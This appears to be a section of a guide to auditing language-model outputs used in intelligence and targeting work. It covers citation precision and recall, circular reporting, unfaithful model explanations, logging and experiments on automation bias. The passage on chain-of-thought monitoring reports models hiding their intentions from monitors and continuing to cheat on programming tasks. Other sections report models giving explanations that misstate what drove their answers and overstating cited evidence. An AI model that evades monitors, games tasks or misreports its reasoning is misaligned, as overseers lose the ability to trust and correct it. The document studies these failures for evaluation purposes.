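In December 2024, ODNI issued Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, which applies the directive to public and commercial information. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 standard that was not public. Pangea Research, which explains these rules to practitioners outside government, reports that the new version is the first to cover AI. Analysts must cite an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge its contribution, including the model version, the prompt and the settings. A practitioner guide, *ICS 206–01*, also lists the tool's measured performance and the origin of its training data. If a commercial provider sells data it didn't create, the citation should also name the original owner and any changes made since.

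*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a software vendor's blog post by Mason, reproduces a sample descriptor for generative AI. The descriptor names a fictional platform and quotes the prompt, which asks for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader cannot tell from it whether the citations that came back were genuine.

Pangea Research writes that the standard treats AI tools as sources. This makes sense for a score that a model calculates, and an ODNI adviser told GovCIO Media & Research that analysts can now cite such scores and "how they were determined" (*IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*). But when a model summarises a report, the report is still the evidence, so the reader needs citations for both the report and the model. The standard doesn't clearly cover a model's summary of classified reporting, although ICD 206 still applies to the finished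 product.

### The audit, step by step

1. Split the product into single claims. "The group has kept rockets in the warehouse since 2024 and guards it at night" contains three: the rockets, the date and the guards. The judging instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, leave out transitions and summaries of claims that already have citations.
2. Open each cited passage, in the version the model received. Web pages and database entries change, so today's version may differ.
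3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, distinguishes full support, partial support, contradiction and insufficient material. A source that supports only one part of a claim gives partial support, and failing to obtain a source does not count as a contradiction.
4. Follow the passage to the original report. If the cited document is a summary, find what it summarises, and continue until reaching the person or sensor that made the observation.
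5. Record when the observation took place and how reliable the original source was.

The auditor should judge whether a citation supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true. If the cited source doesn't support the claim, a better source may show that the claim is true, but the original citation is still wrong.

Auditors must also decide in advance which sentences a citation covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A stricter auditor would apply it only to the last sentence and count the others as uncited.

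In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), people took about ten minutes to check each sentence from AI-written reports. At that rate, two people who each checked the same 40 claims would need more than 13 hours in total. Tracing each passage to its origin would take longer.

### Forty claims and fifty citations

Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to, or a necessary part of it. In an invented example, a model writes a product on storage sites in one town, with 40 claims that need citations and 50 citations. The cited sources fully support 30 of the claims, so recall is 30/40, or 75%. Only 38 of the citations support their claim or a necessary part of it, so precision is 38/50, or 76%.

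Precision and recall are close here, but they can differ widely. Deleting the 12 bad citations would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 75%. A developer could also raise recall by attaching many more documents to every claim, but this would lower precision. Definitions of a correct citation also vary. *DEEPRUBRIC* counts a citation as correct if the passage supports some key points of the claim, so its precision figures aren't comparable with those from a stricter test.

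Neither number measures whether the citations are independent. The product cites five documents for its main judgement, that Building 12 is an active ammunition store. The auditor traces each document back to its source.

| Cited document | Date | Origin of the statement about Building 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly area summary | June 2026 | Target database |
| Labelled satellite image | June 2026 | Label copied from the target database; the image shows only a roof |
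| Allied service's report | May 2026 | The US assessment below |
| US assessment | 2024 | Target database |
| Model-written site profile | July 2026 | Target database |

The database entry is based on a single observation from 2017. All five citations pass the support test, because each document describes the building as an ammunition store. Suppose six of the 30 supported claims depend entirely on this entry. Without the entry, 24 of the 40 claims (60%) would have support.

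Counting copies as separate evidence can greatly inflate a probability. Suppose that before anyone reads the documents, there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the building is an ammunition store, and that each independent report of this triples the odds. Five independent reports would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise the probability to about 98%. Five copies of one report would triple the odds only once, which gives about 43%. On ICD 203's scale, 98% is "almost certain" and 43% is "unlikely". An audit should therefore give the number of separate original observations alongside precision and recall.

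### Four sourcing faults

| Fault | Invented example | What an automatic checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The model cites a report that no agency issued | A register of genuine reports |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | The cited report mentions Building 12 but not ammunition | The cited passage and its context |
| Correct source that is out of date | The model accurately repeats the 2017 observation as current | The date of observation and any newer evidence |
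| Circular reporting | Five documents repeat one database entry | The origin of every document in the chain |

An invented source is the easiest of the four to catch, because software can look up its identifier. The software should also compare the title, because the identifier may belong to something else. In a test reported in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), one search returned a nonexistent article with the identifier of an unrelated paper.

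Evaluators commonly have a second language model compare each claim with the cited passage, to find sources that exist but don't support the claim. These checkers also make mistakes. The one Hirsch and colleagues built gave the same verdict as people on 76% of 50 sentences.

Most automatic checkers miss outdated sources and circular reporting because they compare a claim only with the passage it cites. The claim "Building 12 is an ammunition store" would perfectly match the 2017 entry. According to press accounts, an outdated entry led to the Minab strike, and that entry could have passed the same check. Software can flag old observations if the database records their dates, but someone still has to look for newer evidence.

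Circular reporting is harder to detect, because each document can accurately repeat the one before it. Software can trace a claim back only if each document records where the claim came from, and an allied service may withhold that information to protect a source. In a study by Al Kalbani and colleagues, the models summarised 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in Europe. One summary called the plume a moist layer, as several of the articles do, but the 1968 paper that first described it defines it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. An expert caught the mistake, but checking the summary against those later articles would not have revealed it.

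### How accurate models' citations are

Web addresses are the easiest citations to measure in bulk. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested those cited by ten search-backed systems. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% didn't open. Between 3% and 13% probably never existed, because they didn't open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. This second range is approximate because the archive doesn't have every page. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing addresses, fewer than 1% of the addresses in the models' final answers were confirmed as broken.

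A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 research questions, fetched the pages the models cited and had another model judge those pages. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic. But only 39% to 77% of citations supported the stated facts, depending on the model, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing best. An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025), found a similar range of 40% to 80%.

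More searching made the citations less accurate. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, though the links still worked and the linked pages were still on topic. An agency shouldn't assume that an agent that reads more reports will cite them better.

These scores may be somewhat too harsh. The judge failed a citation when it was uncertain, and a model that cites once per paragraph is penalised if the source covers only the last sentence. The models are also several versions old. Still, checking only whether each link opens would have missed most of these failures.

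Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall in three leading open-source research agents, using 20 questions from *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a common test for such systems. Recall was 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. The system with the lowest recall ran on a much smaller model and repeatedly attributed precise but made-up statistics to real sources.

Al Kalbani and colleagues' test is closer to an agency's situation, because the models worked from a fixed set of documents. When asked for a supporting quotation from each article, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code gave 201 quotations in all, every one copied word for word. Google's NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. All three tools were much worse at judging how fully an article discussed the plume. They classified between 40% and 79% of the articles that mention it only in passing as substantial discussions. A model that makes the same mistake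 with intelligence reports could treat a report that mentions a building in passing as a report about that building.

A claim can also overstate the evidence even when every cited document supports it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this "smoothing". For each main conclusion in an AI-written report, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and contrary evidence. A judge then scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence they found. On the largest of four question sets, the judge rated conclusions as materially overstated 27% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The judge may be too strict, since a human checker agreed with only 62% of its "materially overstated" ratings in a sample.

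This happens partly because the models often don't open the pages they cite. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of its cited pages. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% and worked mostly from short search excerpts. In the warehouse report, such an excerpt could end before "until last autumn". When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Making only one of these changes helped much less.

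None of these studies used classified reporting, so an agency has to measure its own system. Published research on open-source intelligence is little help because most of it doesn't distinguish a drafted report from a verified one, as *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found.

### Why the model's explanation is not a record

An analyst who doubts a judgement can ask the model for its reasons, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Neither text is a record of what caused the answer. When asked afterwards, the model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, without access to a log of its earlier calculations. Reasoning written beforehand can influence the answer, because the model uses it as input when generating the answer, but much of the calculation never appears in words.

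To test whether a model's explanation reflects what influenced its answer, researchers change something in the prompt that affects the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. The researchers read 426 explanations for such answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

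Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that reason at length before answering. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39% of the time. In the forecasting study described earlier, the models' reasoning also almost never mentioned the later events that were affecting their answers.

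In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Citations have the same weakness. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite work by van Dort and Heuss, who found that whether a model cites a passage is separable from whether its statement came from that passage. A model could therefore produce a sentence from its training data and then cite a report that happens to match. An auditor would find that the report supports the sentence, but if a newer report contradicted the old one, the model might go on repeating the old claim.

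Written reasoning can still be useful evidence, especially on hard tasks. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to solve a long problem without writing out the steps. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made tasks hard enough to require written steps, and models then needed substantial help to hide what they were doing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues caught far more cheating on programming tasks when their monitor could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they trained the model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and often kept cheating.

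The reply is convincing about what reasoning can reveal. If a model writes that it is ignoring a contrary report, an evaluator should take that seriously. But reasoning that doesn't mention an influence is weak evidence that there was none. The models tested are all old, so an evaluator should repeat the tests on the model in use.

Evaluators can test directly whether a model relies on a report by changing the evidence. If the model names one report as decisive, the evaluator removes it and runs the same prompt again. Suppose the model calls Building 12 active in 18 of 20 runs with the report and 17 of 20 without it (invented figures). Either the report mattered little or another document contains the same information, so the evaluator should also remove any documents that repeat it. Restoring them all and replacing "ammunition" with "cement" throughout would then show whether the model is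 using the documents or repeating something from its training data.

### Logs for rebuilding an output

To find out why a product contained an error, an investigator needs records made at the time. Asking the model again is not enough, because the same prompt can produce a different answer, and the supplier may have replaced the model.

| Record | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether a change of model or settings came before the error |
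| Full prompt, including hidden instructions | Whether the wording steered the answer |
| Searches, results and passages supplied, with dates | Whether the system found the contrary report and passed it to the model |
| Each intermediate note and the final output | Where a caveat or citation disappeared |
| Every human edit, with name and time | Whether the model or a person introduced the error |

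Suppose a finished product omits a 2025 image that shows Building 12 empty. The omission could have three causes, which look the same in the finished product but need different repairs. If the image isn't in the search results, the search program failed. If the model received the image but didn't mention it in its draft, the model failed. If the draft mentions the image but the final text doesn't, the edit log records who removed it.

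Detailed logs are especially important for agents that pass notes to one another. Hirsch and colleagues used the logs of Nvidia's AI-Q to trace errors in its final reports. The component that writes research notes made mistakes in 71% of the sentences they sampled, and the component that assembles the report made mistakes in 31%. Yet 85% of the errors in the final reports came from the assembling component, partly because many of the faulty notes never reached the report. A developer who looked only at each component's error rate would probably have tried to fix the note-writing component first. Telling the assembling component not to use information without citations raised citation recall from about 65% to 70% in a test on 50 questions.

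ICD 206 requires agencies to keep a record of sources that may change, such as web pages, for at least a year, or longer for some products with a stated time horizon. An investigation could outlast the one-year minimum, so an agency that uses a model in targeting should set a longer period for sources, prompts and retrieved passages.

The logs need testing too. An evaluator can pick 20 finished products at random and ask someone who didn't work on them to trace the main judgement in each to an original observation, using only the stored records. If that person succeeds with 12, the other eight judgements can't be traced in practice, even if they have many citations.

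## Measuring whether people catch the model's errors

Most plans for using a language model assume that the person reading its output will notice its mistakes. A good log shows afterward which component or person introduced a mistake, but an evaluator has to run an experiment with people to find out whether users would catch such mistakes in time.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

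Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. The analyst makes a commission error by accepting the model's false label of the warehouse as an active weapons store. An omission error occurs if the model's summary leaves out the traders and the analyst misses them because he or she never opens the original report.

People also reject good advice from models, which researchers call algorithm aversion. For example, an analyst might dismiss a model's correct warning that a database entry is nine years old. The Vincennes crew did something similar when they believed a colleague over a correct readout. An evaluator who counted only the wrong outputs that people accept would give a perfect score to an analyst who ignored the model completely.

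*From Text to Trust* (2025) uses two common measures. Over-reliance is the share of the model's wrong answers on which the person's decision matched the model's. Under-reliance is the share of the model's right answers on which the person's decision differed. Neither measure shows what the model caused, because people would have made some of the same mistakes without it, so the evaluator also needs results from unaided people on the same cases.

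### Designing the experiment

The evaluator randomly assigns analysts to three groups, which all work on the same cases with the same documents. One group works without the model, one uses the system as it normally runs, and one uses it with an added safeguard, such as having to open the source report before accepting a claim. If analysts chose their own groups, the heaviest users of the system might be the most careful or the most trusting, and the evaluator couldn't separate the system's effect from the effect of those traits.

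Time limits should match the real task, even if that means the 20 seconds per name that one officer in Gaza described.

The evaluator plants errors in some of the model's outputs. Ideally, these are mistakes the model made in earlier tests, because invented ones may be easier to spot. The planted errors should include missing caveats as well as false statements, since most failures on required content in *MA-Bench*, the test of military staff briefs, were omissions.

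The evaluator should also choose the cases for seeding at random. The cases a model gets wrong by itself are often harder for people too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, unaided people correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences that an AI fact-checker got right but only 61.5% of those it got wrong. Without random seeding, an evaluator could easily mistake the difficulty of the cases for an effect of bad advice.

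Analysts in the test should know that the model can be wrong, as real users do, but not which outputs contain errors or how many. The error rate in the test should be close to the model's error rate in actual use. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If half the advice in a test is wrong, users may become suspicious and be more careful than they would be at work.

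A realistic error rate requires a larger experiment. Suppose the model errs in 5% of cases and each analyst reviews 60 cases, so each sees three errors. A group of 40 analysts then has 120 chances to catch an error. If the group catches 40% of the errors, the 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 49%, and somewhat wider in practice because some analysts are more careful than others. Three such groups need 120 analysts, more than many agencies could spare. An evaluator who has to use fewer analysts and a higher error rate should report that rate.

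Each analyst gives a judgement and a probability before seeing the model's advice, and again afterwards. Comparing the two shows whether the advice corrected a mistake, caused one or changed nothing. But committing to an answer first is a safeguard, so if real users see the advice straight away, the test would measure a safer procedure than the one in use. In that case, half of the group with the ordinary system should skip the first judgement.

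### A higher average with fewer errors caught

In a hypothetical test, analysts working alone are right in 80 of 100 cases, and the model is also right in 80. For simplicity, assume that unaided analysts do equally well on the cases the model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. With the model's help, the analysts are right in 95% of the cases it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong.

| Cases | Analysts alone | Analysts with the model | Change |
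|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that the model gets right | 64 right | 76 right | +12 |
| 20 that the model gets wrong | 16 right | 8 right | −8 |
| All 100 | 80 right | 84 right | +4 |

The team's score of 84% is higher than the analysts' or the model's alone, and it would probably please a buyer who saw no other figure. But when the analysts work with the model, they catch half as many of its errors as they would have avoided by themselves.

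The improvement in the analysts' average accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If a new region or dialect cut the model's accuracy to 70% and the analysts kept relying on it in the same way, they would be right only 78.5% of the time, which is worse than they do without it. The model helps only when its accuracy is above about 73%, and the analysts have no easy way to notice when it falls below that.

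The average also gives every mistake the same weight. The model prevents 12 mistakes and causes eight, so it does more harm than good if the mistakes it causes are on average more than one and a half times as serious as those it prevents. That could easily happen in targeting, for example if the 12 were storage sites that analysts would have overlooked and the eight included a school mistaken for a target.

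The analysts' remaining mistakes are also more concentrated in the cases that the model gets wrong. Those cases account for four of their 20 mistakes without the model and 12 of their 16 with it. Colleagues who use the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if they worked without it.

An evaluator should therefore report both rows of the table as well as the average, and set a minimum for each. For example, an agency might require that analysts do no worse on cases the model gets wrong than they would without it.

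### Experiments with pilots, the public and cadets

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested people on a simulated flight with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Those without the computer did better than those who had a very reliable but imperfect one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers and that the response rate was far lower with the aid than with instruments alone. Analysts could be more tempted to skip a check, because they have to open and read a report rather than glance at an instrument, but the students had far less experience than a working analyst.

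Professional pilots have the same problem. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots used to computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also "remembered" seeing signals that had not appeared, which is another reason to record what people do during a test instead of asking them later.

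In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions can't prevent it. The review predates general-purpose language models, and most of the systems it covered gave alarms and recommendations like those in a cockpit.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time. When the advice supposedly came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people with the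 least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the most.

Those rates measure how often the advice changed people's answers, including changes to the right answer, so they are not error rates. Many of the switches were reasonable, because participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The results suggest that a little familiarity with AI can make people more suggestible, but they don't predict how often a trained analyst would accept a false claim.

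Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which a careful viewer could tell when the advice was wrong. After adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. The paper's headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they are shares of all AI-advised rounds, including those in which the advice was right.

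The cadets may have done better because they were much better at the task, with 77% of practice rounds right against 52%, or because they took part three years later, after ChatGPT had become widely known. The adjustment for practice scores helps, but the experiment can't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were also students on an introductory course, not officers running a targeting cell.

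Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds and the public did so in 45%. These figures are probably far too high. The cadet figure is based on 516 rounds, which is about the total number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524), so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and had nothing to change. To measure under-reliance, an evaluator should count only cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

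These aircraft experiments tested only commission errors. Nobody could make an omission error, because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answer.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medical trials are closer to intelligence analysis in that a doctor reads a short account of a case, weighs several explanations and has to commit to one without being sure.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations.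 The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the loss on those would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was presumably larger.

Doctors in the trial did much worse with flawed advice than with good advice. The trial had no group without the model, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

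An experiment on mammograms had the same gap but included more experienced readers. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

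In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4o. With the assistant, one of the doctor's top three diagnoses was correct in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3% without it. The assistant also ran in the unaided consultations, hidden from the doctors, so the researchers could tell how often an unaided doctor would have made the same mistake as the assistant.

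Doctors often made the same mistake without the assistant. When its main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the diagnoses from doctors who saw it matched the wrong suggestion, compared with 38.8% from doctors who didn't. A score that counted every match as over-reliance would have been 55.8%, although the assistant accounted for at most 17 points of that. With so few doctors, even the 17-point difference could be due to chance, and the data fit anything from a slight benefit to a large harm. Some of the study's authors also work for the company that makes the assistant, which is a conflict of interest. Still, running the model for the unaided group without showing them its suggestions is a good idea, and an intelligence agency could copy it cheaply.

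Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians given access to GPT-4 didn't reason significantly better than physicians with conventional resources, even though the model did well by itself.

The models in these trials are old, but that matters less than it would in a test of the model alone, because the wrong advice in the Pakistani trial was deliberate and the radiologists' reaction to a supposed AI suggestion didn't depend on any model. Other differences between the trials and intelligence work limit the comparison more. A patient rarely tries to deceive the doctor, and a doctor can often order another test, whereas an analyst may have to wait weeks for new reporting. The share of wrong advice was also far higher than a good model's error rate. The trials are good evidence that trained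 professionals often follow wrong advice from a language model, but an agency shouldn't use their percentages to estimate how often its own staff would do so.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested AI tools with serving personnel in a series of two-week trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second, in summer 2025, teams with and without AI tools matched weapons to targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that the software took about eight seconds to generate ten options, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's options would not have worked. He gave the example of the tool matching an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for clouds.

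The U.S. Department of War stated that the software was about as accurate as people and that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One algorithm needed a small adjustment to raise its share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. If 10% of 6,000 solutions were invalid, a crew would receive 600 invalid solutions in an hour. No crew could check all 6,000, so it would depend on the solutions the software put first.

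Results from the third trial were better. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, reports that 97% of the plans from the best tools were viable and tactically valid, and that the tools took under a minute. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The difference is large, though it compares the best tools with typical people. The organisers saw no hallucinations, and an initially sceptical lieutenant said her trust in the tools had grown.

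Neither account reports how many bad options operators caught or accepted, or how many good ones they rejected. Growing trust could mean that operators had learned when to rely on the software, or that they had stopped checking it. The Air Force could test which in a later trial by adding a few flawed plans to the list, including one that uses an infrared weapon under cloud, and recording which plans crews choose. Such a trial would have more realistic crews, scenarios and time pressure than any of the survey experiments.

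### Changing what the user sees, and when

Some safeguards have helped in experiments, but several obvious ones have done nothing or made matters worse. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which one of the simplest, making people answer before they see the model's advice, reduced over-reliance. The West Point cadets all answered first, which may be one reason they so rarely followed wrong advice. Other ways of making people think harder can reduce accuracy. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts designed to make people examine a model's plan for a writing task. People who saw a "what if" prompt were the most accurate at telling sound output from flawed output. Those who saw a prompt about the plan's assumptions, alone or with the "what if" prompt, were less accurate than people who saw neither.

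How well people catch errors also depends on what the screen shows them. Jain and colleagues gave different groups different parts of an AI fact-checker's output for 280 sentences it was unsure about. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, with a short explanation of each. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with unaided people.

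| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | +8 points | No significant change | Jain and colleagues |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | +15 points | Significantly worse | Jain and colleagues |
| Verdict and confidence score | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Jain and colleagues |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change | Jain and colleagues |
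| Two likely answers with explanations | +17 points | No significant change | Xu and colleagues |

Quoted evidence was the only display in the Google DeepMind study that helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. An intelligence agency could likewise show analysts the relevant passages and withhold the model's conclusion until they have reached their own, which would also encourage them to check sources. However, the people in the study were online recruits checking facts on the web, and after more practice their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence then no longer helped, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no aid. An evaluator should therefore repeat the experiment after users have had a few months with the system.

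Showing a confidence score did not protect people in that study, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated. People also respond to claims about testing. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", but in only 4.6% when told that it was still in training. Advice with the better label was no more likely to be right in the experiment, though Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Telling staff that a model has passed an evaluation may make them check it less, so an agency that does this should also tell them which kinds of error the model still makes.

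Evidence on explanations is mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases, which they diagnosed either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. A plain diagnosis and a list of five possibilities gave smaller gains that could be due to chance. But the step-by-step output was also right more often, in 80% of cases, against 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. Among cases that all three formats got right or all three got wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage, so it may have helped mainly by giving better answers.

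The results for lists suggest a risk in ranking targets. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists chose it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% when a plain diagnosis was wrong. The model made errors on different cases in each format, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. In *From Text to Trust*, adding a language model's analysis to another AI's recommendation did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance in two tasks, predicting people's income and predicting whether offenders would reoffend.

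### Training and second reviewers

The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. A 20-hour course didn't protect the Pakistani physicians from the model's errors, though the study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the damage. West Point's cadets did well, but perhaps for reasons other than their training. The clearest benefit in these studies came from long experience of the task itself, as with the mammograms. An agency might therefore improve error-catching more by having analysts regularly work cases without the model than by giving them another course on AI. It can test this by giving each kind of training to a different group of analysts and comparing how many seeded errors each group catches.

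Adding a second reviewer helps only under certain conditions. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examined data from students who classified images of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When only 10% of the images were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. This follows from the arithmetic of majority votes. If each person is right with probability *p*, and they err independently, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is higher than *p* when *p* is above one half and lower when it is below.

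In the invented test, each analyst working with the model is right on only 40% of the cases the model gets wrong, so a majority of three would be right on 35%. On the cases the model gets right, the majority would be right 99% of the time, up from 95% for a single analyst. Overall accuracy would rise again, from 84% to about 86%, but the team would catch even fewer of the model's errors.

The result is better if two analysts review each nomination separately and either can stop it. If they err independently, together they would catch 64% of the model's errors. They would also wrongly stop about 10% of sound nominations, instead of 5%, but a wrongly stopped nomination usually needs only a second look. The benefit shrinks quickly if both analysts trust the same outdated record, so the second reviewer should work from the original reports, without the model's summary or the first reviewer's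 opinion.

An agency can also have people judge only the cases the model is least sure about. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was high and sent the rest to people, which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people saw the evidence. Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on a wider range of tasks and gained only 0.4 points. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence didn't indicate which cases needed a person. The model was wrong and the human majority right in only 8.9% of cases, which also limited the possible gain.

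### Seeding errors in routine work

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in a simulated baggage check rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1%. If the same happens with text, reviewers will catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves. The better model may still be safer. In an invented example, if its error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the share of errors that reviewers miss doubles from 30% to 60%, uncaught errors fall from 3% of outputs to 1.2%. But a reviewer who misses 60% of errors is still a weak safeguard for any single strike.

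Agencies could keep reviewers alert by seeding errors in their daily work and telling them each time whether they caught one. Epping and colleagues tested something similar on a platform where people label medical images. In the real work, 20% of the cells were cancerous. Workers also labeled images with known answers, mixed in with the real work, and received feedback on those. They missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work when half of the known-answer images were cancerous than when 20% were.

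Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments that tried several ways to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images was no better than having two people screen each case, so an agency that already has two independent reviewers may gain little from seeded errors.

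In all of these experiments, people searched pictures and knew what they were looking for. A missing caveat in a summary is harder to define and takes longer to find, so an agency should measure the effect on its own staff before relying on it. It should also count false alarms, since reviewers who expect planted mistakes may start to reject sound outputs.

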